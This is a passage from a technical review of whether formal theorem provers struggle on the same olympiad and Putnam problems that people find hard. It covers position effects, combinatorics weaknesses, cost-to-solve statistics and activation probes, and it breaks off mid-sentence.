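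The most direct evidence on position comes from Ax-Prover, an agent that Breen and colleagues ran on 660 Putnam problems. It solved 92 of them. Position 1 accounted for 39 per cent of the solved problems, and positions 2 to 6 accounted for 25, 16, 9, 7 and 3 per cent.

These are shares of the solved problems, not solve rates. If the benchmark contains equal numbers of problems from each position, Ax-Prover solved about 33 per cent of first problems and under 3 per cent of last ones. Despite this steep drop, the correlation between failure and position is only about 0.29, because Ax-Prover failed on most problems in every position. Even if all 92 successes had been in position 1, the correlation would have been only 0.59. Correlations based on pass or fail therefore shouldn't be compared between provers with very different success rates.

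Several newer problem sets have difficulty levels that their creators assigned. FATE has three levels of abstract and commutative algebra. Kung and colleagues' Lean-IMO-Bench has a Basic and an Advanced half. AbstractAlgebra, from Breen and colleagues, takes its easy problems from the first section of a textbook and its intermediate ones from later sections.

| Problem set | Prover | Solved at each level, easiest first (%) |
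|---|---|---|
| FATE | AxProverBase | 98, 66, 24 |
| FATE | Goedel-Prover-V2, 64 attempts | 49, 2, 0 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | LEAP | 83, 57 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | Aristotle | 77, 20 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 10, 0 |
| AbstractAlgebra | Ax-Prover | 72, 56 |
| AbstractAlgebra | Kimina-Prover | 12, 14 |

Success falls with level in every row except the last, where both figures are low. Mathematical hardness alone could produce this pattern. The level labels can also hide differences between subjects. LEAP solved every algebra and number-theory problem at both levels, so its success declined only in combinatorics and geometry.

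Many widely cited results have no breakdown of this kind. The January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard, as Requena and colleagues reproduce it, gives only each system's total, and Liu and colleagues report miniF2F totals without splitting them by source. Yu and colleagues divide their 5,560 FormalMATH problems by subject and by school or undergraduate level, but level is a poor guide to difficulty. An early version of Goedel-Prover proved 17 per cent of the school algebra problems and 50 per cent of the undergraduate ones. The school problems include olympiad questions, which can be much harder than a standard undergraduate exercise.

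Some published difficulty levels are based on prover results. Breen and colleagues tested Ax-Prover on three groups of problems sampled from a large competition set. It solved 81 per cent of those that Kimina-Prover had proved during its training, 47 per cent of those that only people had proved in Lean, and 26 per cent of those with no formal proof. This shows that problems hard for one prover tend to be hard for another, but it doesn't measure how hard contestants found them.

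### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof's results at the 2024 IMO seem to contradict the idea that provers fail where people fail. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved Problem 6. It failed on Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. DeepMind gave Problem 4, a geometry problem, to a different system.

However, five problems are too few to show whether AlphaProof's failures are related to human difficulty. It failed two of the five, and if there were no relation, all ten possible pairs of failures would be equally likely. Even the most human-like result, failing exactly the two problems that people find hardest, would happen by chance one time in ten. A one-sided rank-sum test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however the problems are ordered.

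The actual result is well short of that. Problem 6 was the hardest and Problem 1 the easiest by number of full solutions, so the two failures can rank third and fourth at most, for a sum of 7. Four of the ten possible pairs have a sum of 7 or more, so p is 0.4. If Problem 2 was harder than one or both of the failures, p rises to 0.6 or 0.8. Ranking by average mark could in principle put Problem 3 last instead of Problem 6, but p would still be at least 0.2.

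The 2024 result isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because it rules out only a near-perfect match between how hard problems are for AlphaProof and how hard they are for the contestants. Even if the two correlated at 0.5, AlphaProof would still often solve one very hard problem and miss an easier one.

Results from more years would quickly make it easier to rule out chance. If a prover failed exactly the two hardest of five problems in each of two years, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 100. Each year's run would need the same prover and the same amount of computation.

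### When provers solve nearly everything

PutnamBench has enough problems for a proper test, but the best systems now fail on few of them. Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover appears three times on the January 2026 leaderboard that Requena and colleagues reproduce, with a different spending limit each time. The last column below shows the highest correlation between failure and position that each result allows, if the 672 problems divide equally among the six positions.

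| Spending limit | Solved | Unsolved | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 172 | 0.74 |
| $400 | 637 | 35 | 0.34 |
| $1,400 | 668 | 4 | 0.11 |

At the $1,400 limit, the correlation would be only 0.11 even if all four unsolved problems were in position 6. As the limit rises, pass-or-fail results stop distinguishing between problems, since one that took a few dollars and one that took a thousand both count as solved. This is why the correlation falls across the three rows, not because Aleph Prover becomes less human-like as it spends more money.

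Moalla and colleagues count only 670 of the problems as solvable, so two of the last four failures may also be on faulty statements that no system could prove.

### Cost to solve

The replacement measure is the resources a prover uses to reach its first correct proof, counted in computation, money or attempts. It still distinguishes between problems when a prover solves all of them. For an unsolved problem, the value is censored, meaning that it is unknown but greater than what the prover had used when it stopped.

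As with failed proof searches, researchers shouldn't drop these problems. Entering the spending limit as the cost would understate it. If every problem had the same limit, a rank correlation can treat the unsolved ones as tied for last place. If the limits differed, a better choice is the concordance index, which looks at pairs of problems:

$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order for prover and people} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties in cost}}{\text{comparable pairs}}$$

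A pair of problems is comparable if people found one harder and we know which one took the prover more computation. We know this if the prover solved both, or if it solved one with less computation than it used failing to solve the other. A concordance of 0.5 means no association, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The 2025 Putnam provides a worked example. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) lists the minutes that five systems took on each of the 12 problems. Aristotle solved ten, taking between 25 and 420 minutes, and failed on A5 and B4. If we assume that it spent at least 420 minutes on each failure, and use each problem's position in its session as the human measure, then 40 of the 59 comparable pairs are in the same order, 16 are in the opposite order and 3 are ties, so C is 41.5 / 59, or 0.70.

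A regression can include mathematical hardness as well. One version is

$$\log(\text{cost}_i) = a + b\,D_i + c\,X_i + e_i$$

where $D_i$ is the human difficulty of problem $i$, $X_i$ is its measured hardness and $e_i$ is random error. Each solved problem contributes the probability density of its observed cost, and each unsolved one contributes the probability that its cost exceeds the limit. The coefficient of interest is $b$. Aleph Prover's results would fit this framework if its developers published which problems it solved at each limit. If each higher limit only added to the problems already solved, 500 cost up to $100, 137 cost between $100 and $400, 31 cost between $400 and $1,400, and 4 cost more.

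The method assumes that the decision to stop does not depend on how the attempt is going. If engineers end a run early because it looks hopeless, a low limit becomes a sign of a hard problem, and the estimates are biased.

### Solving times on the 2025 Putnam

Kung and colleagues give times for LEAP on the same 12 problems. Putting unsolved problems last, the rank correlations between solving time and position are:

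| System | Unsolved | Correlation with position |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | A5, B4 | 0.58 |
| LEAP | none | 0.51 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | none | 0.47 |
| Axiom | none | 0.45 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A5 | 0.23 |
| MerLean-Prover | none | 0.07 |

All six correlations are positive, but every 95 per cent interval includes zero. LEAP's runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. Some solve times differ greatly from what a problem's position would suggest. MerLean-Prover solved A6, supposedly the hardest problem of its session, in 25 minutes, its second-fastest time. It took 161 minutes, its second-slowest time, to solve B1, supposedly one of the easiest. All six systems either took longest on A5 or failed to solve it.

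The provers' times don't match each other closely either. Among the four provers that solved everything, the pairwise correlations range from 0.28 to 0.68 and average 0.46, so a prover's times match position about as well as they match another prover's times. One possible explanation is that a single run is a noisy measurement. Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover eight times on each of four graduate-level theorems, and one theorem took between 0.86 and 2.77 hours. Another took 3.8 hours on average but 17 hours in a separate trial run.

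Noise of this kind makes real correlations look weaker. If repeated runs of a prover correlated at 0.7 across problems, a true correlation of 0.5 with human difficulty would appear as about 0.42. Averaging the logarithm of compute over several runs reduces this effect.

The correlations also depend on the unit used to measure effort. Kung and colleagues also report how many tokens LEAP and Axiom used. When tokens replace minutes, LEAP's correlation with position falls from 0.51 to 0.23, while Axiom's rises from 0.45 to 0.67. Axiom's token figure is the only one of these eight correlations whose interval excludes zero. Reporting it alone would be cherry-picking, so researchers should choose a unit before seeing the results. Minutes depend on how many processes run at once and how busy the servers are, while token counts leave out the time Lean takes to check proofs.

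Published figures also need checking against each other. Li and colleagues list Axiom's time on B5 as 254 minutes and Kung and colleagues list it as 354, which looks like a copying error in one of the papers. The second figure, together with a small difference on A2, raises Axiom's correlation from 0.45 to 0.49. The papers differ more on which problems Aristotle failed. When Kung and colleagues ran it themselves, it solved B4 but failed on A5, B5 and B6, so only A5 was unsolved both times.

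### Informal models as a reference point

Language models that answer in ordinary language offer a useful comparison, since they almost certainly hold information about human difficulty.

Human experts graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's informal proofs of the problems behind Lean-IMO-Bench. Kung and colleagues quote scores of 55.2 per cent on the Basic half and 17.6 per cent on the Advanced half. That decline is larger than LEAP's and smaller than Aristotle's. Formal provers can therefore show a human-looking pattern across levels without writing in ordinary language. But two levels are a crude measure, and the informal scores include partial credit, which is not available in Lean.

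Some correlations in this literature don't involve people, though they look relevant. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 language models and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty. They state that these estimates don't measure human difficulty. If the estimates predict how often another model succeeds, that would show only that the models agree with each other.

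The same work also tested models on questions that had been rephrased, given different numbers or padded with distracting information, on the assumption that these changes left human difficulty the same. Models went from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than from wrong to right. The assumption is doubtful for distracting information, which probably makes a question harder for people too. But if it holds for rephrasing, a model can fail because of a change that hardly affects people, even though it was trained on more human writing than anyone could read. This is another reason why a weak correlation between a prover's failures and human scores doesn't rule out stored knowledge of human difficulty.

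## Combinatorics as a test of whether provers fail where people fail

Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging finite collections of objects, such as tilings, colourings and the moves of a game. It is one of the four subjects on the IMO, along with algebra, number theory and geometry. Both problems AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024 were in combinatorics. Two failures are little evidence of a pattern, but AlphaProof shows the same weakness on a much larger set of problems.

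Comparing a prover's failure rates across subjects can separate what is hard for the prover from what is hard for people. If a prover fails much more often on combinatorics problems than on algebra problems that people find equally hard, something other than human difficulty causes many of its failures. The prover might still contain information about human difficulty, because within combinatorics it could fail most often on the problems that people find hardest.

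### AlphaProof's success by subject

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's solve rates on formal-imo, their Lean collection of past IMO problems, at four levels of compute per problem. The two highest levels include test-time reinforcement learning.

| Computation per problem | Algebra (%) | Number theory (%) | Combinatorics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
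| 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

AlphaProof solved a larger share of algebra problems with its smallest budget, two minutes of computation, than it did of combinatorics problems with its largest, which is 360,000 times as big. Extra computation also widened the gap. The odds of solving an algebra problem were 6.4 times the odds of solving a combinatorics problem at the smallest budget and 10.4 times at the largest.

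The last two combinatorics figures match 13 and 15 problems solved out of 74, the smallest total that gives both percentages. If that total is right, the 95 per cent interval for the final figure is about 13 to 31 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

Exam position alone probably doesn't explain why AlphaProof does worse on combinatorics than on algebra. Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest of their sessions. Suppose a third of the algebra problems come from those positions. Even if AlphaProof solved all the other algebra problems, they would account for only 66.7 of its 72.6 percentage points, so it must have solved at least 18 per cent of those in positions 3 and 6. If it did exactly that and were equally good at combinatorics, about 97 per cent of the combinatorics problems would have to be in positions 3 and 6 to bring its rate down to 20.3 per cent. That is implausible, since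 the 2024 exam had a combinatorics problem in position 5 and the 2025 exam had one in position 1.

To measure the human gap, we need contestants' marks by subject within each position. Nobody seems to have published this breakdown for the problems in formal-imo. If the human gap were as large as AlphaProof's, only about 9 per cent of contestants would solve the combinatorics problem in a position where half would solve an algebra problem. The organizers order problems by expected difficulty, so they would have to misjudge combinatorics badly, year after year, to produce a gap that large. AlphaProof's gap is therefore probably much larger than the human one, but we would need the marks to confirm this.

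A subject gap can also create a false correlation with human difficulty. Suppose a prover fails 80 per cent of combinatorics problems and 26 per cent of the rest, regardless of position. If combinatorics makes up half of the problems in hard positions and a quarter of those in easy ones, the prover fails 53 per cent of the hard group and 40 per cent of the easy group. Its failure rate is higher on the problems people find hard, even though position has no effect within any subject. Researchers should therefore calculate correlations within each subject before combining them.

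AlphaProof is also weak in subjects other than combinatorics. On Putnam problems, with 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 66.7 per cent in number theory and 64.3 per cent in analysis, but only 38.9 per cent in linear algebra and 35.0 per cent in geometry. An explanation that applies only to combinatorics would not account for these differences.

### Problems that are awkward to state in Lean

Wieser (2024) announced AlphaProof's result on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, and within an hour readers were discussing the two failures. One reader, Andy Jiang, had expected computers to do well in combinatorics, since they can count by brute force, simulate games and look for patterns in small cases. Another replied that people also find combinatorics problems and their solutions very hard to formalize.

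If awkward formal statements cause the failures, provers should fail most often on problems with long Lean statements, and the same models should do much better in ordinary language.

The best evidence on how hard combinatorics problems are to state in Lean comes from *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 such problems with Lean statements. It includes 36 IMO problems, 42 textbook exercises and ten problems at about middle-school level. Six people wrote the statements, each with more than a year's experience with Lean. Almost every IMO-level problem took them over three hours, and some took more than eight. Not counting comments and imports, no statement in miniF2F or FIMO is longer than 15 lines, while nearly all the statements over 30 lines come from CombiBench.

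The longest problem describes a game in which two players build bridges between islands. The English version takes a paragraph, but the Lean version has to define a game state, a legal move, a strategy and a win. As printed, the Lean version defines the winner using a function marked `partial`, and Lean proofs can't use the definition of such a function. So it appears that no prover could solve the problem as written, however well it reasoned about the game.

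Liu and colleagues tested ten models on CombiBench, with up to 16 attempts per problem. Kimina-Prover Preview, which then held the miniF2F record with about 81 per cent, solved the most problems, with seven. It must therefore have missed at least three of the ten middle-school problems. Three smaller provers solved none, and six general-purpose models solved between one and four when given the answers.

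One of the textbook exercises is to prove that no 2 × 2 magic square exists. The first row and first column have the same sum and share a corner, so their other entries must be equal, but a magic square can't repeat an entry. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro proved this in Lean. The other models could probably have explained the argument in English, so they seem to have failed at writing Lean rather than at combinatorial reasoning.

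### Missing lemmas and missing practice

Liu and colleagues also blame Mathlib, which they say contains few theorems about combinatorics. The natural test is to add combinatorics lemmas to the library and rerun the same prover. If missing lemmas are the cause, the prover's combinatorics results should improve while its results in other subjects stay about the same. An agent that searches the library would suit this test better than AlphaProof, whose network was trained on an older version of the library.

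The existing evidence is indirect. Mathlib now contains complete proofs of both combinatorics problems that AlphaProof missed in 2024, so Lean can express such proofs once someone has found them. A prover can also learn to work around missing lemmas. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports that retraining the team's prover on its own attempts at a problem helped it use definitions with few supporting lemmas. AlphaProof's version of this training helped least in combinatorics. Between 12 TPU-hours and 500 TPU-days, its odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6 in combinatorics, compared with 2.0 in number theory and 2.3 in algebra. This suggests that missing lemmas weren't the whole problem, unless AlphaProof was bad at inventing replacements.

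A shortage of training problems is an equally plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues found no combinatorics problems in miniF2F, FIMO or the undergraduate exercises of ProofNet, and only 29 in PutnamBench. Joseph Myers said in the forum discussion that this is because people who build benchmarks tend to leave out problems that are hard to state in Lean. The same bias probably affects machine-translated training data, since long statements with new definitions give a translator more chances to make mistakes.

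AlphaProof's curriculum could have made the shortage worse. It gave a tenth of the full weight to problems that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved. AlphaProof would therefore train less on a subject where it rarely succeeded, even if the training set contained plenty of problems in that subject.

To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of a prover on the same amount of data and give one a larger share of combinatorics. AlphaProof's training data hasn't been released, so outsiders can't check how much combinatorics it contained.

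### Inventing a construction

In many combinatorics problems, the solver must find the largest or smallest number with some property. This usually means finding an arrangement that achieves the number and proving that nothing does better. In Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, for example, a snail must cross a board with hidden monsters. The solver has to give a strategy that guarantees success within three attempts and prove that two attempts aren't always enough.

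If finding the arrangement is the obstacle, giving it to the prover should remove most of the difficulty. Giving it only the final number is a much weaker test, because an answer like "three attempts" doesn't reveal the strategy. In CombiBench, Kimina-Prover solved seven problems whether or not it received the answers, but an effect would be hard to detect with so few successes.

*ComBench* (2026) comes closer to the right test. It collects olympiad combinatorics problems, lets models answer in ordinary language, and uses a program to check any colouring, set family or counterexample they propose. This can catch a solution that reads well but relies on a construction that doesn't work. Researchers could do something similar in Lean by adding a correct construction to the problem statement and measuring how much less compute the prover needs to solve the problem.

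Provers can invent some mathematical objects. For Problem 5 of the 2025 IMO, a two-player game, Aristotle found the winning strategies and introduced a function that isn't in the problem statement to help track the state of play. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that provers are generally unable to invent what a proof needs.

### Pictures and small cases

People often solve combinatorics problems by drawing them. If provers struggle with combinatorics because they can't draw, they should do worse on problems where people rely on a diagram than on other problems with the same human solve rate. Nobody seems to have labelled a benchmark by whether people rely on a diagram, but some individual proofs are informative.

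One problem in the 2002 Putnam was to prove that, given any five points on a sphere, some hemisphere (including its edge) contains at least four of them. A person can picture a great circle through two of the points. At least two of the other three lie on the same side of it, so the hemisphere on that side contains at least four points, counting the two on its edge. AlphaProof's proof uses the same argument with a vector in place of the circle. It builds a matrix from two of the points and a row of zeros. The determinant is zero, so some non-zero vector is perpendicular to both points. The proof then checks which side of the corresponding plane each of the other points is on.

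Aristotle avoided relying on a picture in a different way. Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO concerns lines through grid points in a triangle, and people typically use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a drawing but tedious to justify in Lean. Aristotle instead used derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. The Harmonic Team say the proof was unlike most human proofs they had seen.

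Sometimes no easy formal argument can replace a picture. A 2004 IMO problem asks which rectangles can be tiled with hook-shaped pieces. People take for granted that the hooks line up with the grid. Myers thought that proving this in Lean would probably require general results about tilings, which might take as much work as the rest of a large project he was formalizing. CombiBench omits this problem because the problem statement includes a picture. The reliance on pictures is hard to separate from the awkwardness of Lean here, since a person who had to justify every step would face the same extra work.

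Small cases should favour machines, as Jiang expected. One CombiBench exercise is to count the ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 20 with no two consecutive. A person would look for a counting argument. Gemini used a Lean command that ran through all 1,140 choices and confirmed the answer, 816. Some systems, including Goedel-Architect, ban this command, so a problem that is trivial for one prover can require a real argument from another.

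Brute force stops working when a problem covers every possible board size or opponent. Wieser pointed out that simulating a game can suggest a strategy, but a proof has to show that the strategy works against every reply.

### Whether the gap has lasted

Provers were still weak at combinatorics in 2025. Aristotle solved every problem on that year's IMO except Problem 6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also missed it, as did the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that wrote their solutions in ordinary language, so working in Lean can't be the only reason for the failures. People found the problem very hard too, although five contestants had perfect scores that year, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

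Problem A5 on the 2025 Putnam was a similar outlier. It asks which pattern of rises and falls is shared by the largest number of permutations. All six systems in the earlier comparison of solving times struggled with it, and it was the only problem that Chung and colleagues' Goedel-Architect failed to solve. It was also meant to be hard for people, since it was the fifth problem in its session.

Informal models may have had an advantage on some combinatorics problems. Chung and colleagues studied nine competition problems that Goedel-Architect couldn't solve from the Lean statement alone in 4 to 12 runs on each. It solved all nine when they gave it an ordinary-language proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They think such proofs help most when an argument depends on the structure of the whole problem, as in counting tiles. But Goedel-Architect ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the improvement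 might have come from Gemini's better mathematics rather than from ordinary language.

By mid-2026 the strongest systems had largely closed the gap on competition problems. h1 had a perfect result on the 2026 IMO and missed only two PutnamBench problems, so it must have solved at least 27 of the 29 that Liu and colleagues classed as combinatorics. Jurnalul reports that informal systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks on the same IMO under official grading. Only seven of the 666 contestants did. Jurnalul also mentions perfect scores for four other models, but these came from an investor's own test, graded by AI agents.

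Provers have also proved combinatorial results outside competitions. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) reports that AxiomProver, given only the statements of the paper's three main theorems, proved all three in Lean. Li and colleagues tested MerLean-Prover on 23 well-known theorems. It proved ten, including several in combinatorics, such as the Paris–Harrington principle.

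Weaker systems still struggle with combinatorics. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that its system, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 17 of the 55 CombiBench problems that require only a proof. Most of the 17 were textbook exercises, although 22 of the 55 came from the IMO or its shortlists. LEAP's failures on Lean-IMO-Bench were all in combinatorics and geometry.

AlphaProof's weakness shrank in stronger provers, which suggests that it didn't reflect a fixed difference between formal provers and people. Models, training data, libraries and search methods all improved together, so the results don't show which explanation was right. Running a 2026 agent with a 2024 copy of Mathlib would show how much the library contributed, and running the agent without informal reasoning would show how much that reasoning contributed.

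## Probing value networks for human difficulty

A prover can hold information about human difficulty that its failures and solving times don't show. Researchers can look for it in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a proof state. The value network is a natural place to start because it already estimates a kind of difficulty.

No published study seems to have probed a prover's value network for human difficulty. The closest studies probe language models that solve problems in ordinary language. Human difficulty is easy to decode from those models, but much of a probe's accuracy can come from the wording of the problem.

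### What value networks learn to predict

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) describes a prover from Meta whose value network estimates the chance of proving a goal. The value is the probability the network assigns to the label PROVABLE rather than UNPROVABLE. Its training targets come from the prover's own searches. A goal gets a target of 1 if the search solved it and 0 if every tactic the network proposed led to a dead end. A goal that the search visited often but did not settle gets the search's latest estimate of its chance of being proved.

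A goal labelled 0 may still be true, since another network might have proposed a tactic that worked. Solved goals all get 1, whether the proof takes three steps or a hundred. On a set of 160 mathematical identities, the prover solved 78.1 per cent when unsettled goals got estimates as labels. When they got 0 instead, it solved 63.1 per cent, slightly less than the 65.6 per cent it solved with no value network.

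InternLM2.5-StepProver learns from comparisons between states. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, build two kinds of training pair. In one, both states lie on a successful proof and the state nearer the end should score higher. In the other, a state on the successful proof should score higher than a sibling that the search did not manage to finish. The usual loss for this kind of training is

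$$-\log \sigma\big(V(\text{better}) - V(\text{worse})\big)$$

where $V$ is the value output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both states in a pair come from the same theorem, so adding 100 to the value of every state in one theorem would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore never compares the difficulty of two theorems directly. Wu and colleagues nevertheless used the values to rank unproved theorems, and kept searching only on the half that looked most solvable. This could work if similar states get similar values whichever theorem they belong to. However, Wu and colleagues say they have no stable metric for judging value networks.

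The value networks in AlphaProof and NanoProof estimate how many steps remain in a proof. AlphaProof's value is more negative when the predicted remaining proof is longer, though Chen and Jiang note that a very low value can also mean a dead end. NanoProof's network assigns a probability to each depth from 1 to 64, using one bin per depth, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average. For example, if it assigns 70 per cent to a depth of 3 and 30 per cent to a depth of 10, the estimate is 5.1.

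Depth here means the longest branch of the remaining proof, not the total number of tactics. Suppose a goal splits into ten cases, and the prover has a 95 per cent chance of solving each. HyperTree Proof Search multiplies these chances to get 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. NanoProof's target is one more than the depth of the deepest case. HyperTree Proof Search can therefore rate a theorem as risky when NanoProof rates it as easy.

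The systems also differ in how much their value labels depend on human proofs. Lample and colleagues left the value network untrained until it could learn from the prover's own searches. Kripner and Straka first trained NanoProof's value network on the depths of human proofs in Mathlib, after a program had broken compound tactics into smaller steps. But these depths do not measure human difficulty, because they depend on which lemmas Mathlib already contains. Such labels can also be heavily skewed toward small numbers. *LeanProgress* (2025), which trains a separate model to predict remaining steps, had to rebalance its training data by proof length, because otherwise a model can do well by always guessing a small number.

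All these targets describe the prover's own progress. Sonoda and colleagues formalize this in their theory. Lean's response to a tactic is deterministic, so a perfect prover would succeed within a fixed budget with probability 1 if a short enough proof exists and 0 if not. A value between 0 and 1 reflects a particular prover's limitations. Like failure rates, value outputs should therefore correlate with human difficulty only because both depend on mathematical hardness.

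### Fitting the probe

The probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts human difficulty. Researchers run each Lean statement through the frozen, trained network and record the activations at the initial proof state. They use this state because it contains only the problem, while later states also depend on the tactics used so far.

In NanoProof, each layer represents a token with 1,664 numbers. The network's input is the proof state followed by a marker that requests either a tactic or a value, and researchers can record the activations at either marker. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for problem $i$ and $D_i$ is its human difficulty, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimize

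$$\sum_i \left(D_i - b - w \cdot h_i\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with 1,664 weights could fit 800 training problems perfectly, even if their difficulty labels were random.

Researchers also have to choose the layer, the marker and the size of the penalty, $\alpha$. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, try eight penalties from 0.001 to 10,000, pick the best combination on validation problems, and use the test problems only once. With NanoProof's 26 layers and two markers, eight penalties would give 416 combinations. The best of 416 scores is partly due to luck, so the test problems must play no part in the choice.

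Test problems should come from different contests and years than the training problems. Problems from one exam share setters and a style, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 papers from the same year even share some problems. Theorem names can also leak information, since a miniF2F name such as `amc12a_2019_p21` gives the contest, year and problem number. NanoProof's input leaves out the name, but Wu and colleagues describe a common prompt for tactic-writing models that includes it.

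A high test score means little until researchers compare it with simpler predictors:

- **The value output.** The fair comparison uses all 64 bin probabilities, since a probe could beat the average merely by picking up how spread out the prediction is.
- **The statement's length, topic and vocabulary.** Long statements and certain subjects may be harder for everyone.
- **An untrained network.** A network with random weights still passes on information about which symbols appear in the statement, and a probe can use it.
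- **Shuffled labels.** If researchers shuffle difficulty labels across all problems, the test score should fall to about zero. If they shuffle only within each exam and the score stays high, the probe is mostly recognizing which exam a problem came from.

Statement length and topic can account for much of the difference in a prover's success rate between two groups of theorems. Gangloff gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B 32 attempts at each of 8,539 Mathlib theorems. It solved 38.1 per cent of randomly chosen theorems but only 8.2 per cent of those that people had singled out as notable. Among theorems that were not singled out but came from the same area and had statements of similar size, it solved 17.5 per cent. Matching on area and size therefore reduced the gap from 29.9 to 9.3 percentage points.

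### Human difficulty in language models

Lugoloobi and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They used 3,775 AMC problems, each with a difficulty score estimated from student results. They trained probes on the model's activations from before it began to answer, using 800 problems for training and validation and 2,975 for testing. One probe predicted human difficulty and another predicted the model's own success rate. For comparison, they made both predictions from the words in the problem, giving more weight to rarer words. The table shows rank correlations on the test problems.

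| Model | Human difficulty, from activations | Human difficulty, from words | Model's success, from activations | Model's success, from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

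The activations clearly predict human difficulty better than the words do. However, the words alone reach a correlation of 0.72 or more, so a correlation of 0.7 from a prover's activations would not be impressive by itself. Statement length reached only 0.15, so it is far too weak to be the only comparison. If the training and test sets contain problems from the same exams, some of the activations' advantage over the words could come from recognizing the exam.

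The probes predicted human difficulty better than the model's own success. This may be partly because the model's success rates are noisier, rather than because the activations contain more information about people than about the model. The human scores come from large numbers of students, whereas GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, it would still succeed on all five attempts about a third of the time. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem and show a similar gap.

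As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between the human difficulty scores and the difficulty predicted by the success probe also fell, from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the success probe became less accurate and noisier predictions weaken the correlation. But at every level of effort, the success probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did, which supports Lugoloobi and colleagues' conclusion that human and model difficulty are distinct.

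The length of the model's answers followed human difficulty more closely as effort increased. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably. If strong provers behave similarly, the computation they need to solve a problem could track human difficulty even after their failures no longer do. The analogy is loose, however, because the model had trained on vast amounts of ordinary text and saw the problems in English. It may have seen people discuss the same problems or recalled where they appeared in the exam.

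### What a successful probe can miss

A second study shows that a probe on a model's activations can do only slightly better than a strong baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether two Qwen3 models had reached the right answer to hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC, the probability of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, of 0.81 for both models. A predictor that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

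Before testing, Subhnil and colleagues decided to credit the activations only if they improved the score by at least 0.05. The activations did not meet this threshold. The text predictor was a flexible model based on decision trees. A simpler linear version did worse, so comparing a probe only with that version would have exaggerated the value of the activations.

The study also shows that different probes can give conflicting results on the same activations. Some wrong answers contained a step after which the model almost never recovered, while others remained recoverable to the end. In the larger model, the first probe scored the unrecoverable answer higher in 76 per cent of pairs. A second probe, with different training labels and a different design, did so in only 40 per cent. If a probe ranks two olympiad problems in the order people would, that ranking may partly reflect how researchers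 built the probe. Researchers should choose one design in advance and check whether reasonable alternatives give the same order.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed the chess network of AlphaZero, the system on which DeepMind modelled AlphaProof. The network had learned only from games against itself, yet they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, such as which side had more material. These concepts describe the board and help a player win, so a strong chess network may compute them even if it has learned nothing about people.

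The same is true of mathematical hardness. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe could tell which intermediate statements in a logic problem were provable, and did so more clearly in networks with more layers. A logic solver produced the labels, so they involved no human judgement. A prover's activations may contain similar information about how much work a proof needs. If so, a probe for human difficulty would use it.

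### Controlling for hardness

Researchers must therefore test whether the activations predict human difficulty better than prover difficulty and mathematical hardness do. Imperfect measures of hardness bias this test even more than they bias comparisons of failure rates.

Suppose a network's activations contain true hardness and nothing about people. As in the earlier example, let human difficulty correlate 0.8 with true hardness and the available hardness measure correlate 0.7. A probe trained to predict human difficulty will find the hardness information, since this is the best predictor available. After controlling for the measure, the probe's prediction would still correlate with human difficulty at

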